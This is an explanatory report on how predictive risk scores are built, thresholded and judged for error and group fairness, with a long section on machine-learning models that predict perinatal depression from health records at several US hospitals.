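# Machine-learning prediction of depression, student success and tax eligibility: what public-sector pilots have shown about error and fairness

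## How a risk score is made, used and judged

Risk prediction in the public sector uses statistical models to estimate how likely an outcome is in each case. A health service may want to identify patients who are depressed, a college may want to identify first-year students who will not return, and a tax agency may want to identify households that claimed a refundable credit (the state pays out any amount above the tax owed) without being entitled to it. Each institution has more cases than its staff can review, and it has years of records on earlier ones. A model trained on those records gives each new case a risk score, and staff usually start with the highest.

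*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes similar systems in bail hearings, hospital wards, job centres and housing offices. According to the paper, some predict well on their training data but do not help the people they score. Critics also worry that errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

The evidence comes from three settings, which do not carry equal weight. In a routine deployment, an institution uses the scores in its daily work. In a pilot, it uses them on real cases for a limited time to help decide whether to use them more widely. In a test on past records, researchers calculate the scores a model would have given people whose outcomes are already known, and the scores don't affect how anyone is treated. Many published error rates come from tests on past records, which cannot show what nurses, advisers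 or auditors would have done with the scores.

### From past records to a score

A model of this kind learns from a table in which each row is a past case. Most columns hold facts the institution knew at the time, and one column, the label, holds the outcome. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) built such a table for a large US public university. It had a row for each of 93,457 students on residential programmes and 58 input columns, including school grades, course load and first-term marks. The label recorded whether the student failed to return the following autumn.

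The pilots tried two common methods, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until those numbers fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small sets of yes-or-no splits, such as whether a student's first-term average is below some value, and each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. Both methods produce a risk score, which estimates how likely the outcome is for one person or one tax return.

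A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training records that will not recur, so its results on those records can overstate how well it will predict new cases. Yu and colleagues therefore trained on the earlier cohorts and tested on the 14,275 students who entered in autumn 2018. A college would likewise train on past students' records to predict outcomes for new ones.

### From a score to a flag

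To flag a case is to single it out because of its score. One way is to flag every case whose score reaches a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend extensive surgery for scores of 10 percent or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians asked in different countries gave acceptable thresholds ranging from 5 to 40 percent. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the choice should rest on medical arguments, and that searching the data for a statistically optimal cut-off is a mistake.

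Many public bodies cannot choose their threshold freely. They rank all cases and take as many from the top as they can handle, so the threshold is the score of the last case they take. A college with few advisers uses its students' scores this way. If 1,000 students are going to drop out and the advisers can see 200, even a flawless model lets them reach only one in five of them.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compared what such an institution gains from a better model with what it gains from a longer list. They measured success as the share of the worst-off people that the list reaches. In a simplified model with bell-shaped outcomes and errors, they compared a small increase in the list's capacity with an equally small increase in the share of variation that the predictor explains. Extra capacity helps at least as much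 whenever the predictor explains between 15 and 85 percent of the variation and the list is no longer than the group it is meant to find. Better prediction helps more when the existing model explains almost none or almost all of the variation. The results were similar in records on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Which of the two an agency should buy still depends on their prices. The result also assumes that flagging someone by mistake does no harm, which may hold for an offer of job counselling but does not hold for a tax audit.

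### Counting the errors

Suppose a model scores 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the problem it is supposed to find. The base rate, meaning how common the problem is in a group, is 20 percent. If the model flags 220 people and 140 of them have the problem, the other 80 are false alarms. The 60 people who have the problem but were not flagged are misses.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
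| False positive rate | Of all cases without the problem, the share that the model flags | 80 of 800, or 10 percent |
| Miss rate | Of all cases with the problem, the share that the model does not flag | 60 of 200, or 30 percent |
| Precision | Of all flagged cases, the share that really has the problem | 140 of 220, or 64 percent |

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. The same 80 false alarms make up 10 percent of the people without the problem, which is the false positive rate, and 36 percent of the flagged people. People without the problem will care about the false positive rate because it is their chance of being wrongly flagged, while an auditor who opens the flagged files will find that 36 percent of them are false alarms.

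The word "positive" is even more confusing, because studies use it differently. Here it always means a flagged case. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use it for a person who truly has the property, flagged or not. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, a study of dropout warnings at an Ontario college, use "false positive" for a struggling student who never reaches an adviser's list, because the prediction is success. This report counts that student as a miss. Medical papers use other names: sensitivity is 100 percent minus the miss rate, specificity is 100 percent minus the false positive rate, and positive predictive value is precision. This report translates figures from all these studies into the terms of the table.

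The three rates in the table change with the threshold, but two other measures, AUC and calibration, assess the scores themselves. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the problem above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 30 percent of cases scored at 30 percent turn out to have the problem. A model can have a good AUC and poor calibration. The tumour model has an AUC of 0.91, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its scores by 100 would not change the AUC, although a woman almost certain to have cancer would then score too low for surgery.

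### Why a good model can raise mostly false alarms

In the example, one person in five had the problem. Suppose only one in a hundred had it, and the model still caught 70 percent of them and wrongly flagged 10 percent of everyone else. Of 1,000 people, 10 would have the problem and the model would catch 7. It would also flag 99 of the other 990, so precision would fall from 64 percent to under 7 percent. The false positive rate, the miss rate and the AUC need not change, because none of them depends on how common the problem is.

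Real models can also have a high AUC while most of their flags are wrong. In *Machine Learning Models for Prediction of Maternal Hemorrhage and Transfusion*, every model for use during labour had an AUC above 0.80. Yet only about 13 percent of the best model's flags were right, because severe bleeding or transfusion occurred in roughly 3 percent of births. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found AUCs from 0.69 to 0.93 but precision of only 6 to 17 percent. They also considered a hypothetical model, slightly better than the pooled results, that is ten times as likely to flag someone who goes on to harm themselves as someone who does not. Among patients leaving hospital after treatment for self-harm, 16 percent of whom harm themselves again within a year, two flags in three would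 be right. For suicide in the general population, with one death a year per 10,000 people, one flag in a thousand would be right. Spittal and colleagues judge the models too inaccurate both for screening and for deciding who gets treatment.

Precision can also look far too good when the data don't reflect how common the problem is. Some researchers use similar numbers of people with and without the problem, which sets the base rate at around 50 percent. One study in the review, of 600 children in emergency departments, reached 90 percent precision this way. With the same miss rate and false positive rate in a population where one child in a hundred harms themselves, about 10 percent of the flags would be right.

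Researchers disagree about whether the AUC is to blame. According to the maternal bleeding study, a high AUC misleads when the outcome is rare. Van Calster and colleagues reject this, arguing that the AUC correctly measures ranking but that no AUC value is enough to make a model useful. Both positions are reasons to look for the base rate and the precision when a developer reports only an AUC. How low a precision is tolerable depends on what happens after someone is flagged, since freezing nine families' tax refunds by mistake does much more harm than making a friendly phone call to nine people who are fine.

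### Two groups, one model

The 1,000 people in the first example are group A. Group B is the same size, but the problem is half as common in it. In both groups, the model catches 70 percent of true cases and has a false positive rate of 10 percent.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with A's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the problem | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 140 | 70 | 70 |
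| False alarms | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| All flags | 220 | 160 | 110 |
| Precision | 64% | 44% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |

More than half of the flags in group B are wrong, even though nobody has treated group B differently. To make B's flags right as often as A's while still catching 70 percent of true cases, the model would have to cut B's false alarms from 90 to 40, which would lower B's false positive rate to 4.4 percent. People without the problem would then be more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Catching more true cases would not close the gap either. If the model found all 100 true cases in B and still raised 90 false alarms, 53 percent of its flags would be right, which is still a smaller share than in A.

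An institution that buys its model from a vendor may be limited to post-processing, which means changing the scores or thresholds after the model is trained. Post-processing does not produce the last column of the table either. A higher threshold for group B removes false alarms but also some of the 70 true cases, so B's miss rate rises.

This arithmetic drew wide attention through a dispute about American criminal courts. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Black defendants who did not reoffend, they found, were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings belong together. The measures obey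 one equation:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

For group B with A's precision, the equation gives a false positive rate of (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (0.36 ÷ 0.64) × 0.70, or 4.4 percent. If two groups have equal precision but different base rates, their false positive rates or miss rates must differ, unless the model makes no false alarms. In the county records ProPublica used, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so any version of COMPAS with equal precision for both groups would have had unequal error rates.

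Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result about the scores themselves, without a threshold. They set out three conditions that sound equally reasonable: scores should be calibrated within each group, the average score among people who have the problem should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score among people who do not have it. All three can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

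The two groups show why. Within each group, calibrated scores add up to the number of people who have the problem. Suppose that, in both groups, people with the problem score *x* on average and people without it score *y*. Then 200*x* + 800*y* = 200 in group A, and 100*x* + 900*y* = 100 in group B. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the model is never wrong. Scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the exceptions. This holds whether a computer or a panel of officials gives the scores.

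An institution therefore has to choose which kind of equality between groups matters most, and the consequence of a flag is a sensible guide. Chouldechova analysed penalties, where an unequal false positive rate means that people in one group are wrongly penalised more often. Where a flag brings help, the people the model misses have the most to lose. Neither theorem justifies a particular gap, because a badly built model can produce far larger differences between groups than the base rates require, and the base rates themselves may be wrong.

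### Why leaving race out does not even out the errors

A common proposal is to exclude race, sex and similar facts from a model's inputs. Excluding them can make matters worse, and precision in the two-group example would still differ because the groups have different base rates.

Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, used the past records of 931,186 women to test the effect of removing race from a US model that helps decide how often a woman should have a mammogram. The AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.682 to 0.677. But among women screened every year, the model without race predicted only 61 percent of the advanced cancers that Black women developed, and 28 percent more than Asian women developed. The share of Black women with advanced cancer whom the model rated at intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3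 to 47.5 percent, so its miss rate for them doubled. Advanced cancer is about twice as common among Black women as among white women, and the remaining inputs did not account for enough of that difference. Including race also led to more false alarms. The model with race placed 58.5 percent of all Black women in those two risk bands, against 24.1 percent without it, and most of the extra flags were false alarms.

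A second medical test, *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, supports the same conclusion. The race-blind model underestimated the risk of Black participants in data where family histories were more incomplete for some racial groups than for others. In Yu and colleagues' dropout models, adding sex, minority status, family income and parents' education did not change accuracy and made errors only slightly more even across groups. The effect of such inputs varies from case to case, so an institution has to measure it.

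### What the label leaves out

All these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the true one. Often it is a proxy label, an outcome that the institution has on file and uses in place of the one it cares about. For example, a recorded diagnosis is used as a measure of depression, but it misses depressed people who never see a doctor. Liu and colleagues describe the best-known case, which Obermeyer and co-workers uncovered in 2019. A tool widely used in American health care selected patients for extra support by predicting their future medical costs. Its cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had poorer access to care, and the researchers found large racial disparities when they measured health directly.

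Coston (2026) stresses in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that testing a model against the proxy it learned from cannot reveal whether it predicts something other than the intended outcome. She gives the example of the British welfare department, which used inaccuracy in a claim as its label for fraud and so grouped honest mistakes with deliberate ones. She also describes a hypothetical depression tool that picks out people with anxiety or chronic pain, who may need different treatment. She proposes checking that a model predicts its intended outcome clearly better than the outcome it should ignore.

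Adding inputs to a model does not correct a bad label and can make the resulting error worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed district. If the district has little influence on crime itself, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since police there catch a larger share of them. But a model trained on arrests will learn, correctly, that this person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood as an input therefore improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction of crime. This is the best argument for withholding an input, and it depends on how the label was produced, not on whether the input is sensitive.

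Even accurate labels may exist for only some cases, because the outcome is known only where somebody chose to examine or admit the case. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. A court learns whether a defendant skips trial only if a judge released that defendant, the standard example in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022). A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, mostly learns that a claim was wrong by auditing it. Liu and colleagues cite work on lending in which tests on approved applicants were misleading about both accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

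Statisticians can correct for the gap if the files contain everything that influenced the decision and every type of case had some chance of being examined. The first condition fails when, for example, a judge is influenced by a defendant's behavior in court that the files don't record. For such situations, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible error rates rather than a single rate. The simplest solution is to examine some cases at random, but this takes staff time and bothers people whom nobody suspects.

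### What a pilot can find out

A pilot can test whether the scores are accurate, whether the errors fall evenly across groups, and whether acting on the scores helps anyone. Each question needs its own study design, and answering one does not answer the others.

A model's accuracy should be tested on records not used in training, either later ones or ones from another place. A vendor's figures are a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals routinely use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked the model, they found that it had missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospital patients.

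Researchers check whether errors fall evenly across groups by computing the same measures for each group and comparing them. Dividing the data this way can leave few cases in a group, even in a large study. Kerlikowske and colleagues had 2.5 million annual mammograms, but their miss rate for Asian women in that part of the study rests on 72 advanced cancers. Smaller institutions will often be unable to tell a real difference between groups from chance.

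The most reliable way to find out whether the scores help anyone is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which people or caseworkers get the flags and researchers later compare outcomes. Accurate scores may make no difference because staff ignore them. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, randomly chosen caseworkers saw a tool's recommendations of programmes for jobseekers but largely ignored them. The people at highest risk may also not be the ones who would benefit from help. An American scheme sent unemployed people to compulsory job services if a model predicted a long spell on benefits, but the predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

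If nobody will agree to a lottery, a regression discontinuity can replace it. If a college offers tutoring to every student who scores above 60, students at 59 and 61 are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates between them is the effect of the tutoring. The method requires records of the scores and a cut-off that staff follow, or at least one that changes the odds of getting help. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, so the college learns little about the students with the highest scores.

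## Predicting depression around childbirth from health records

Perinatal depression is depression during pregnancy or in the year after a birth. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) reports that it affects about 13 percent of mothers after delivery in high-income countries, and that health services never identify nearly half of all perinatal mood and anxiety disorders. Pregnant women see doctors often and so have long medical records, which researchers have used to try to predict who will become depressed.

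Academic medical centres have done most of this work, and few public agencies have run any depression model. In New York, Weill Cornell Medicine and the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals have made a model available to practising doctors. The University of Pittsburgh has tested a short predictive questionnaire on patients without acting on the results. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, Wake Forest in North Carolina and Mass General Brigham in Boston have published tests of models on past records, as have researchers at IBM, who used claims from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The US veterans' health service runs a model that predicts suicide, not depression.

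### From a health record to a prediction

A perinatal model learns from a table with one row per birth. Cedars-Sinai's inputs include the mother's age, race, marital status and type of insurance, the baby's weight, the method of delivery, and any psychiatric diagnosis at least a year old. The original New York model has 32 inputs covering mental health history, other illnesses, pregnancy complications, prescriptions and demographics. Insurance claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to an insurer, contain less information because they leave out any condition that nobody billed for.

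A model should use only facts recorded by the prediction date, because later records could reveal the outcome. The New York researchers tested their model at childbirth and the Boston researchers tested theirs at discharge from hospital, while the Pittsburgh questionnaire goes out in the first three months of pregnancy. An earlier prediction leaves more time to help but gives the model less data.

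Researchers base the depression label on a diagnosis code, an antidepressant prescription, a questionnaire score or some mixture of these. The two most common questionnaires are the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, scored from 0 to 30, and the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), scored from 0 to 27. Higher scores mean more severe symptoms.

*Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* (Ma, Horvath and colleagues, 2025), a test on past records at Wake Forest, shows how much the choice of label matters. The researchers trained the same kind of model on seven versions of the label, five of which appear below.

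| What counts as a case | Women in the data | Share who are cases | AUC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code specific to postpartum depression | 12,284 | 9.9% | 0.70 | 76% |
| Any depression diagnosis code | 12,284 | 15.9% | 0.75 | 55% |
| Edinburgh score of 10 or more | 8,809 | 15.6% | 0.73 | 64% |
| Specific code, or a score of 10 or more on either questionnaire | 8,994 | 22.1% | 0.73 | 55% |
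| The same, without women whose records showed depression in pregnancy | 7,105 | 15.8% | 0.66 | 74% |

Ma and colleagues distrusted the diagnosis codes because many patients give birth at the hospital but see a family doctor elsewhere, so a diagnosis may never reach the hospital's files. A code from before the birth may also carry over into the months after it, whether or not the woman is still ill. But using questionnaires introduced a selective labels problem, because more than a quarter of the 12,284 women had no usable score and were left out of the data, and nobody knows how many of them were depressed.

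Prescriptions are also an imperfect measure of depression. *Estimation of postpartum depression risk from electronic health records using machine learning*, a study of British primary care records, points out that doctors prescribe antidepressants for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder too, which inflates the count of depression cases.

### Who gets the diagnosis

These errors do more harm when they fall unevenly across groups. Medical Xpress (2024) reported a study in which only one in four American mothers with depressive symptoms received a diagnosis of a perinatal mood or anxiety disorder. Among those with symptoms, 67 percent of white respondents received mental health treatment after the birth, compared with 37 percent of Black and Hispanic respondents and about 20 percent of Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander respondents. Diagnosis rates did not differ significantly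 by race. A model that uses prescriptions or therapy as its label for depression would therefore be trained on data with a large racial gap. The gap may be smaller if the label uses only diagnoses, but it varies by place.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 women each include 200 with depression, and doctors diagnose 100 women in the first group and 50 in the second. A model trained on these diagnoses learns rates of 10 and 5 percent, so its scores will average half as high in the second group, although depression is equally common in both. Testing the model against the same records won't reveal the problem, because a woman with undiagnosed depression counts as a false alarm if the model flags her and as a correct decision if it doesn't.

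The British study's model predicted lower risk for non-white women, although earlier research had found their risk to be higher. The researchers suggest that underdiagnosis may explain this. In the New York hospital's 2019 records, doctors had diagnosed postpartum depression about half as often in non-white patients as in white ones. At Cedars-Sinai, where every mother fills in a questionnaire after a live birth, the odds of a positive result were 38 to 47 percent higher for patients from racial and ethnic minorities than for non-Hispanic white patients. The hospitals have different patients, so the contrast doesn't prove that the New York doctors missed cases, but it is consistent with underdiagnosis.

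Questionnaire scores are also an uncertain measure of who is depressed. At Wake Forest, where most cases came from these scores, 25 percent of white women, 24 percent of Black women and 13 percent of Hispanic women counted as depressed. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. The commentary *Underdiagnosis of Postpartum Disorders Across Ethnic Groups* finds no evidence that a two-question version of the PHQ is significantly less valid for Black patients. Wong and colleagues still prefer questionnaire scores to diagnoses as the label, because a hospital can lower the cut-off score for a group that under-reports symptoms but cannot easily correct for missed diagnoses.

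### Reweighing the records

In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Park and co-workers at IBM tested ways to reduce racial bias in such a model. They used the Medicaid records of nearly 600,000 women, according to HealthExec's *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare*, and compared Black and white women. Their main method was reweighing, which gives some records more weight in training without changing the records themselves.

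A record's weight is the share of records with the same group and outcome that we would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share. In the earlier example, 200 people in group A and 100 in group B have the problem. If the problem were unrelated to group, each group would have 150 cases. So a positive case in A gets a weight of 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75, and one in B gets 150 ÷ 100, or 1.5. After reweighing, both groups have a weighted base rate of 15 percent in the training data.

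The original Medicaid model flagged Black women at 0.31 times the rate for white women, and reweighing raised this to 0.79 times, according to *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a review that reports the study's figures. The miss rate for Black women was 19 percentage points higher than for white women before reweighing and 2 points lower afterwards. In a second model, which predicted the use of mental health services, reweighing raised the ratio of flag rates from 0.45 to 0.85 and narrowed the gap in miss rates from 11 points to 2. AHRQ PSNet's *Comparison of methods to reduce bias from clinical prediction models*, a summary from a US government health research agency, notes that reweighing reduced bias more than dropping race from the inputs did.

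These miss rates leave out women whose depression was never diagnosed. Reweighing only moves the model towards equal base rates, which would still be too low for Black women if their true rate is higher.

Wong and colleagues tested their models on the past records of 19,430 Cedars-Sinai patients whom the hospital had screened within nine days of delivery between 2020 and 2023. The models predicted a positive questionnaire, defined by low cut-offs (5 on the PHQ-9, 8 on the Edinburgh scale) or any sign of suicidal thoughts. The researchers left earlier questionnaire scores out of the inputs so that places that do not screen could use the models. The AUC was poor, between 0.61 and 0.64 for three kinds of model, and reweighing lowered it by at most 0.03.

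Before reweighing, the models flagged minority patients more often than non-Hispanic white patients, by 24 percentage points on average, and their miss rate was 18 points lower for minority patients. Reweighing cut the difference in flags to 2 points and left minority patients with a miss rate 2 points higher than that of white patients. White patients were among the least likely to screen positive, and reweighing gave their positive cases extra weight. Wong and colleagues warn that reweighing may therefore have restored a bias that the choice of label had removed.

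The two results are compatible. Claims data probably understate illness among Black women, so bringing the groups' base rates closer together corrects part of an error. Questionnaires record more illness among minority women, and the same adjustment there erases a difference that may be real. An institution needs outside evidence on who is ill to tell which of these it is doing, because it cannot tell from the model's output.

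Cedars-Sinai's *Machine Learning Used to Predict Postpartum Depression Risk* (2024) described the models as predicting risk "independent of racial minority biases". That claim is too strong. Wong and colleagues judged fairness by the rates at which the models flagged patients and missed cases, which is reasonable because the known harm is underdiagnosis. But the 24-point difference in flag rates is much larger than the difference in positive questionnaires can explain, so the false positive rate must also have been far higher for minority patients. A false positive does little harm if it leads to a kind conversation, but some mothers fear what the hospital will do with a flag, and for them the harm is greater.

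### The New York tool

The Weill Cornell model has gone furthest. Its developers trained a logistic regression on the records of more than 15,000 women who were patients between 2015 and 2018, and identified depression from diagnosis codes and a search of doctors' notes. *Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the model before its launch, using the same centre's records for 2019 and 2020 and those of 37,673 patients from a wider research network.

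They used decision curve analysis to help choose a threshold. The method puts a price on false alarms. A doctor who acts at a score of 0.3 accepts a little over two false alarms for each true case, so each false alarm costs 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43, of a true case:

net benefit = (true cases flagged ÷ all patients) − 0.43 × (false alarms ÷ all patients)

In the 2019 records, a threshold of 0.3 had a net benefit of 0.049, equivalent to finding about five cases in every 100 births with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.4 had a slightly higher net benefit of 0.061. The team still preferred 0.3 because it misses fewer women and the proposed responses (educational material, a social work referral, lifestyle advice) do little harm to someone who does not need them.

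The fairness check compared white patients with everyone else, so it could not show how well the model worked for the 555 Black patients in the 2019 data. A review board of the health system objected to the original model's use of race as an input, because no direct causal link had been shown between race and depression, and because doctors would see race on their screens as a leading risk factor without knowing what to do about it. Were, Li and colleagues describe the wider history behind such concerns in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*. For instance, a long-used formula for kidney function included a race correction that overestimated Black patients' kidney function and delayed their referral to specialists.

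Liu, Joly and colleagues compared five corrections. The results for 2019, at a threshold of 0.3, were as follows.

| Version of the model | Precision | Miss rate | Flag rate of non-white patients ÷ flag rate of white patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with race | 48% | 5% | 0.40 |
| Race set to zero, weights unchanged | 54% | 4% | 0.62 |
| Race removed, model retrained | 70% | 6% | 0.49 |
| Reweighed with the hospital's own depression rate | 75% | 34% | 0.49 |
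| Reweighed with a published rate of one in seven | 71% | 29% | 0.50 |
| Race removed and reweighed with the published rate | 70% | 28% | 0.47 |

Liu, Joly and colleagues chose to remove race and retrain the model. Reweighing, which worked best in the Medicaid study, led to many more missed cases here and did little to balance flags between groups. They attributed the difference between the studies to different patients and to their own priorities, which included the review board's wishes. The choice of threshold may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. The AUC stayed at 0.96 or 0.97 in every version, so the reweighed models still ranked patients well, and a lower threshold would probably have caught many of the missed cases.

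None of the versions flagged the two groups at similar rates, which by the usual convention means a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The figures for the chosen version imply that it flagged about 18 percent of white patients and 9 percent of the others. It passed a different test, which allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points, but it flagged so few patients that a gap of that size meant flagging one group at half the rate of the other. The ratio between the two flag rates almost exactly matches the ratio of diagnoses in the hospital's records. Liu, Joly and colleagues say that if the difference comes from underdiagnosis, the model could perpetuate it. In the research network, where the two groups were diagnosed at equal rates, the original model already flagged them about equally.

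An AUC of 0.96 is far above anything at Cedars-Sinai or Wake Forest. This is probably partly because the model predicts diagnosis codes, and many of the women have a psychiatric history. That can't be the whole explanation, since Ma and colleagues also tried diagnosis codes and reached only 0.75. The field grew from 14 studies in 2021 to 65 by early 2025, and *Risk-Stratified Screening for Perinatal Depression and Anxiety*, a review from January 2026, finds the same split across it. AUCs were often above 0.9 in controlled research settings, compared with 0.73 in the Wake Forest records.

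The tool now runs inside Epic, the electronic records software, at three women's health centres. Yiye Zhang, whose laboratory developed the model, described its deployment in a presentation hosted by AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association. The model runs on Microsoft's cloud service, draws on the patient's record through a standard data format and puts its assessment into the doctor's daily schedule. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Clinician Tool Flags Pregnant Patients at Risk for Postpartum Depression*, a warning icon appears beside each patient at medium or high risk, and clicking it opens the risk score, the factors behind it and suggested responses. A history of major depression might prompt a psychiatric referral, and a lack of support at home a call to a social worker.

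The hospital presents this as a deployment, but it is closer to a pilot, with three centres and a study attached. Nobody has published any effect on patients. A randomised trial, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Implementation of a Clinical Decision Support Tool for Postpartum Depression*, will compare usual care with care by doctors who receive the flags. It plans to enrol 160 patients who are at least 20 weeks pregnant, and TrialX showed it as recruiting in August 2026. It will test whether the tool is acceptable and whether patients use more mental health services. At the hospital's recorded rates of depression, 160 patients would include roughly 16 to 23 cases across all groups, too few to show whether the flags prevent any. The accuracy figures also may not apply to the trial, because Liu, Joly and colleagues measured them at childbirth and the trial begins months before birth.

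### How patients received a prediction

The same New York group interviewed 18 patients, eight health professionals and a group of AI developers about the tool for *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2026). Patients feared that a high score could get child protective services involved. Several people could not tell what a score meant in practice. The tool recommended a mental health referral above 30 percent, and a health professional who imagined a patient at 32 percent asked, "But what do I do with this information?" She did not know whether to call the obstetrician, the social worker or psychiatry.

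Krishnamurti, Rodriguez and colleagues published a larger study, *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Prevention-Focused Screener for Perinatal Depression Risk*, in May 2026. A machine-learning model scores their six-question screener, which is meant for women in early pregnancy who have no symptoms yet. Between October 2024 and January 2025, they offered it through the online patient portal of four University of Pittsburgh Medical Center practices.

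Of 1,925 women in care, 810 were eligible. Of these, 787 saw the invitation, 289 opened the link and 255 finished, just under a third of those eligible. Those who finished got a $20 gift card. About 85 percent were white and 77 percent had commercial insurance, so the study provides little evidence about the women health services most often miss.

More than 90 percent of participants found the screener's questions clear and said they had no concerns about answering honestly, and 80 percent thought knowing their risk would be helpful. When asked what would worry them about learning it, 35 percent said anxiety about becoming depressed and 15 percent said not being able to prevent it. Of the 51 women the screener flagged, 14 percent feared a report to child protective services, compared with 5 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Flagged women were also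 slightly less comfortable sharing their answers with their doctor. More than a quarter of them wanted help with childcare, compared with fewer than a tenth of the others. Counselling was the most popular form of help overall.

All of this concerns a hypothetical result, because the researchers withheld the women's scores so that they could later check the predictions against what happened. On the data used to develop it, the screener had an AUC of 0.93, a miss rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 19 percent, but no outside test has confirmed these figures. In this study it flagged 51 of 255 participants, or 20 percent, which is hardly more than the 19 percent it would flag if none of them were going to become depressed. Chance can shift that share by several points in a group this size, but most of the flags are probably false alarms. Two of the researchers own shares in Naima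 Health.

### What a prediction adds to a questionnaire

The obvious alternative to these models is to ask every woman how she feels, using a questionnaire such as the Edinburgh scale, which is short and needs no health record. But the scale measures present symptoms, so it cannot warn of depression months ahead, and some women hide their symptoms out of shame or fear. Many women are never asked. Wong and colleagues note that fewer than one woman in four in Los Angeles receives screening or education about these disorders at her medical visits. A model could help where women aren't screened, and it doesn't require a woman to discuss suicidal thoughts in front of her family.

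Where staff already ask women about depression, the gain from the model is less certain. Ma and colleagues did not compare the model with a simpler rule, but the Wake Forest figures allow a rough comparison. In the data with the mixed label, 1,986 of 8,994 women were cases. At the reported error rates, the model would flag about 1,880 women, about 890 of them cases. Flagging every woman whose record already showed depression in pregnancy, by diagnosis or questionnaire, would flag 1,889 women and find about 860 cases. The model's inputs include those questionnaire scores, and most of its predictive power may come from them. For women without any such sign, the model's AUC fell to 0.66.

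A prediction would be most useful for women with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and researchers at Mass General Brigham built a model only for them. Mass General Brigham's *Machine Learning Model Helps Identify Patients at Risk of Postpartum Depression* describes a test on the past records of 29,168 such patients, about 9 percent of whom became depressed within six months. MGH Center for Women's Mental Health's *Beyond the EPDS* gives an AUC of 0.72 and a precision of 28.8 percent, about three times the base rate, which is a good result for this group. A doctor learns almost nothing from the absence of a flag, because 92.2 percent of the unflagged women stayed free of depression, compared with about 91 percent of all the women in the study. *Beyond the EPDS* nevertheless suggests that the model is particularly useful for ruling the illness out. Accuracy was similar across racial and ethnic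 groups. Adding the Edinburgh score from pregnancy improved the predictions, which is a reason to use the two together. The researchers are now testing the model on new patients.

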